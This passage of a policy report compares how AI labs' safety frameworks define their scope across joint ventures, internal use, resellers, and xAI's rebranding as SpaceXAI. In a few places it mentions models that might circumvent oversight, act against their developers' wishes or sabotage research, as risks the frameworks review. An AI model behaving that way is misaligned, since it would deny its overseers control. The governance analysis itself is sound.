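| Joint ventures and minority stakes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned in the scope clause | Not mentioned |

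"Not mentioned" isn't the same as excluded. The lab may have tested such a deployment anyway, or covered it in another document.

OpenAI is the most precise about which company is responsible for what. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk there. Material changes also go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. One model therefore has two responsible companies in the same group, each with its own regulator.

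Google DeepMind's framework defines its scope by the kind of harm, as "possible severe risks stemming from high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". That definition isn't limited to Google's own models, but the framework's risk process deals with risks from "our models", which most naturally means the ones Google develops.

OpenAI's framework doesn't mention Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, or SB OAI Japan, the venture OpenAI owns with SoftBank. It can still cover unmodified models, because it applies to models "that OpenAI has deployed externally", whoever resells them. It would leave a gap if a venture trained its own model or heavily changed one of OpenAI's, because it has no rule for deciding whether such a model belongs to the lab. SpaceXAI's framework has no such rule either.

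### Internal use and early access

OpenAI's clause covers models deployed "in some cases internally with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", but doesn't list the cases. The clause is also narrower than California's rules on internal use, which give circumventing oversight as only one example of a catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before a model is widely used inside the company.

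Google DeepMind's requirements for internal use depend on the type of risk. If a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network, the company must judge whether its deployment safeguards are good enough before releasing it to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it. If the model could speed up AI research or act against its developers' wishes, the company must also make this judgement for "high-risk internal deployment". This makes sense, because a model that might sabotage research is most dangerous where the research happens. A separate requirement to protect model weights also covers internal models.

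The distinction is harder to apply when a partner's employees use the model, because they are outsiders to the lab but may work beside its staff every day. Google DeepMind's framework also expressly exempts some early access from its critical capability assessment, which tests how close a model is to a dangerous ability. The company may skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment "to a small number of trusted testers" if the responsible internal body first accepts the remaining risk. A pilot with 20 of a partner's engineers might qualify, but 10,000 of its employees would be hard to describe as a small number of trusted testers.

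SpaceXAI's wording on internal use changed between versions. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, included this commitment: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." The June text omits that sentence but contains a broader promise to proceed with "the use of the model" only if the systemic risks are acceptable, which could cover use by the lab's own staff. The lab may have dropped the review or folded it into the general process.

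The December and June versions of SpaceXAI's safety document mention partners and government agencies only as groups that might get a model's full functions when the lab restricts those functions for everyone else. Neither version explains how SpaceXAI would monitor a model once an agency was running it. The December version also allowed some trusted users, such as safety auditors and large business customers, to get answers the model would refuse to give others, but the June version leaves this out.

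Labs can find it especially difficult to monitor how military customers use their models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about the company's possible role in a US strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Even if a framework covers all of a lab's models, the public may learn little from it about deployments the lab can't observe.

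The frameworks also list different sources of incident reports. SpaceXAI's June text includes "downstream modifiers" and "downstream providers", meaning companies that alter the model or build products on it. OpenAI's list includes users, employees, regulators and the press. A partner could use OpenAI's external reporting form, but the framework doesn't set up a separate channel or a deadline for partners.

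### Companies that sell other labs' models

Google competes with SpaceXAI and also sells its models. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* page offers the model to customers and describes it as "from xAI". Customers may contract with Google and pay it, but the model's safety test results come from SpaceXAI. Google DeepMind's promise to assess "our models" most naturally excludes Grok, though Google could still review Grok as a hosted model under other policies.

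Amazon and Microsoft have the same two roles, but they also own stakes in the labs whose models they sell. Amazon builds the Nova models and sells Anthropic's Claude. Microsoft builds the MAI models and sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists separate frameworks from all four companies, so neither investor has taken over reporting for the labs it invests in. It also lists a separate framework from G42, an Abu Dhabi company in which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024.

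In the first version of its framework, in February 2025, Amazon promised not to deploy frontier models it had developed if they crossed certain risk thresholds without suitable safeguards. A promise worded this way covers Nova but not Claude, which Anthropic developed. Leaving Claude out makes sense for capability tests, since Anthropic knows Claude best and Amazon would mostly repeat its work. It makes less sense for security, because Amazon's machines hold copies of Claude's weights, and a customer who wants to know how well Claude is protected needs information from both companies.

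Microsoft is harder to classify because it has the right to modify OpenAI's models. If it sold a retrained version, that version could count as one of "our models" for OpenAI, Microsoft or both. A seller's framework could prevent this confusion by stating whether "our models" includes those the company has adapted from another lab.

### Did the responsible company change when SpaceX bought xAI?

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and Musk said in May that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company (CNA, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks*). But SpaceX still called xAI a subsidiary in its securities filing that month, and named the AI laws of California, New York and the EU among the subsidiary's regulatory risks (MLex, *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing*, 2026). The lab took the name SpaceXAI in July (SiliconANGLE,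 *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

The lab's own documents show that the name of the responsible company changed from xAI to SpaceXAI. Besides the two frameworks, they include xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which EU law requires, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

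| Date | Document | Company named |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | Safety framework | xAI |
| 7 April 2026 | Grok 4.20 system card | xAI |
| 30 June 2026 | Revised safety framework | xAI LLC |
| 12 August 2026 | EU summary of training data | SpacexAI LLC, "Formerly known as xAI LLC" |
| 12 August 2026 | Grok 4.6 model card | XAI LLC, doing business as SpaceXAI |

The two August documents disagree about whether the company has changed its legal name or kept it and now trades under a new one. They probably describe the same company with a new owner, so the responsible entity doesn't seem to have changed. The lab should still confirm its legal name before it registers in New York, where the ownership statement must give the developer's names.

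Neither the June framework nor the August documents make SpaceX responsible for Grok's safety. The state laws don't require them to, because the duties fall on the developer. But a parent company can take over much of the developer's work. The June framework promises encryption, access controls and real-time monitoring without mentioning SpaceX. If SpaceX runs the machines that hold Grok's weights, xAI LLC can keep those promises only with SpaceX's help.

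Press reports make the two companies even harder to tell apart. Deutscher (2026) credits the September release to SpaceX in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. A reader who wanted to complain to the right company or check its filings would have to start with the legal documents.

### Grok and Cursor

Anysphere, the start-up behind the AI coding tool Cursor, also claims some of the credit for Grok. SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares. When Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, Cursor announced that it had "partnered with SpaceXAI to train" it. Cursor called the model "our most powerful model yet", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Peers described Cursor at the time as a "soon-to-be subsidiary" in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, so the two were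 still separate businesses.

The August model card describes Grok 4.6 as "developed in collaboration with Cursor", which makes it close to the example venture. The model trained on anonymised records of how people use Cursor, but the card doesn't give each company's share of the computing. Cursor could be a frontier developer on some readings of California's law if its engineers ran part of the training, but it almost certainly wasn't one if it only supplied data. The EU summary lists only SpacexAI LLC as the provider, which fits the EU's test because the model carries that company's brand.

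Once SpaceX owns both businesses, their revenues will count together, and it will matter less which of them trained the model. The collaboration also affects how readers should treat test results, because Cursor ran one of the card's coding tests, a fact disclosed in a footnote. The conflict of interest is minor for a coding score. It would be more serious if a partner or future affiliate ran the tests for dangerous capabilities and a report presented that company as an outside evaluator.

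The Grok 4.6 system card also lists where the model is deployed, including SpaceXAI's own programming interface and coding agent, Cursor, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and resellers such as Snowflake, Databricks and Cloudflare. The list ends with "and others", which presumably covers Google Cloud, since Google Cloud gives its release date for the model as 21 August, four days after SpaceXAI last revised the card.

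Unless the card indicates otherwise, its results come from the final version of the model that SpaceXAI deployed, so they should apply wherever a reseller runs that version unchanged. Safeguards outside the model may differ, however. SpaceXAI's framework relies partly on filters that check requests about biological and other weapons, and a customer who uses Grok through another company's cloud would need to ask whether the same filters are in place there.

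### Voluntary reports and scorecards

Under the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD publishes voluntary reports in which organisations answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks. Each report covers the organisation that submitted it. When the OECD launched the system in February 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and SoftBank Corp. were among those that had promised to take part. Investors and labs therefore file separately, so a reader interested in a business they share has to compare their reports.

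The Future of Life Institute counts participation in the Hiroshima reports as one of the 37 indicators in its index. Seven experts graded nine companies in summer 2026, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The next table shows how the index treats the seven companies behind the main American frontier models.

| Company | What the index grades | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic | C+ |
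| OpenAI | OpenAI | C |
| Google | Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | Meta | D+ |
| SpaceX | xAI | F |
| Microsoft | Not graded | None |
| Amazon | Not graded | None |

The index graded xAI rather than SpaceX, which had bought it four months earlier. That is reasonable, since a rocket company's record would reveal little about a chatbot. But the index omits Microsoft and Amazon, which run other labs' frontier models for many customers. None of the 37 indicator titles refers to hosted models, joint ventures or investments. The index does cover internal deployments and military use, so it can cover more than a lab includes in its own framework.

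*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the commitments in each company's published framework against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A lab could leave a joint venture out of its framework without losing marks, unless one of the criteria covered ventures.

The *xAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's research centre CRFM, scores xAI as a developer but also covers data collected from any of "a developer's products or services", which can include a social network as well as a chatbot. xAI scored zero for how it tells users that such data is used in training. A reporting boundary based on data can therefore include a sister business that one based on models would miss.

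### A scope clause for the example venture

Suppose the example venture is the developer and has to write its own framework. If it copied OpenAI's wording, the framework would cover the public launch on 1 June 2027, because that is an external deployment. Lab A's staff would count as external users from March, since the venture doesn't control Lab A. Company B's 10,000 employees would probably count as internal users, so the framework would cover their use only "in some cases".

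Google DeepMind's wording would have a similar effect. The venture wouldn't have to assess its safeguards against misuse before giving the model to B's employees, even though many businesses have far fewer customers than B has employees. Labs treat internal users differently because they know their own staff and can watch what they do, but the venture doesn't know B's workforce in this way.

A better clause would cover the model by name wherever A, B or the venture runs it. It would treat everyone outside the development team as an external user, whichever partner employs them. It could also name the company responsible for each duty, as OpenAI does. The venture would be responsible for publishing the framework and reporting incidents, A for the tests, and A's cloud supplier and B for security on their own machines. If B later sold its shares or changed its name, the venture would have to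 update only one paragraph, and readers could still tell who was responsible for what.
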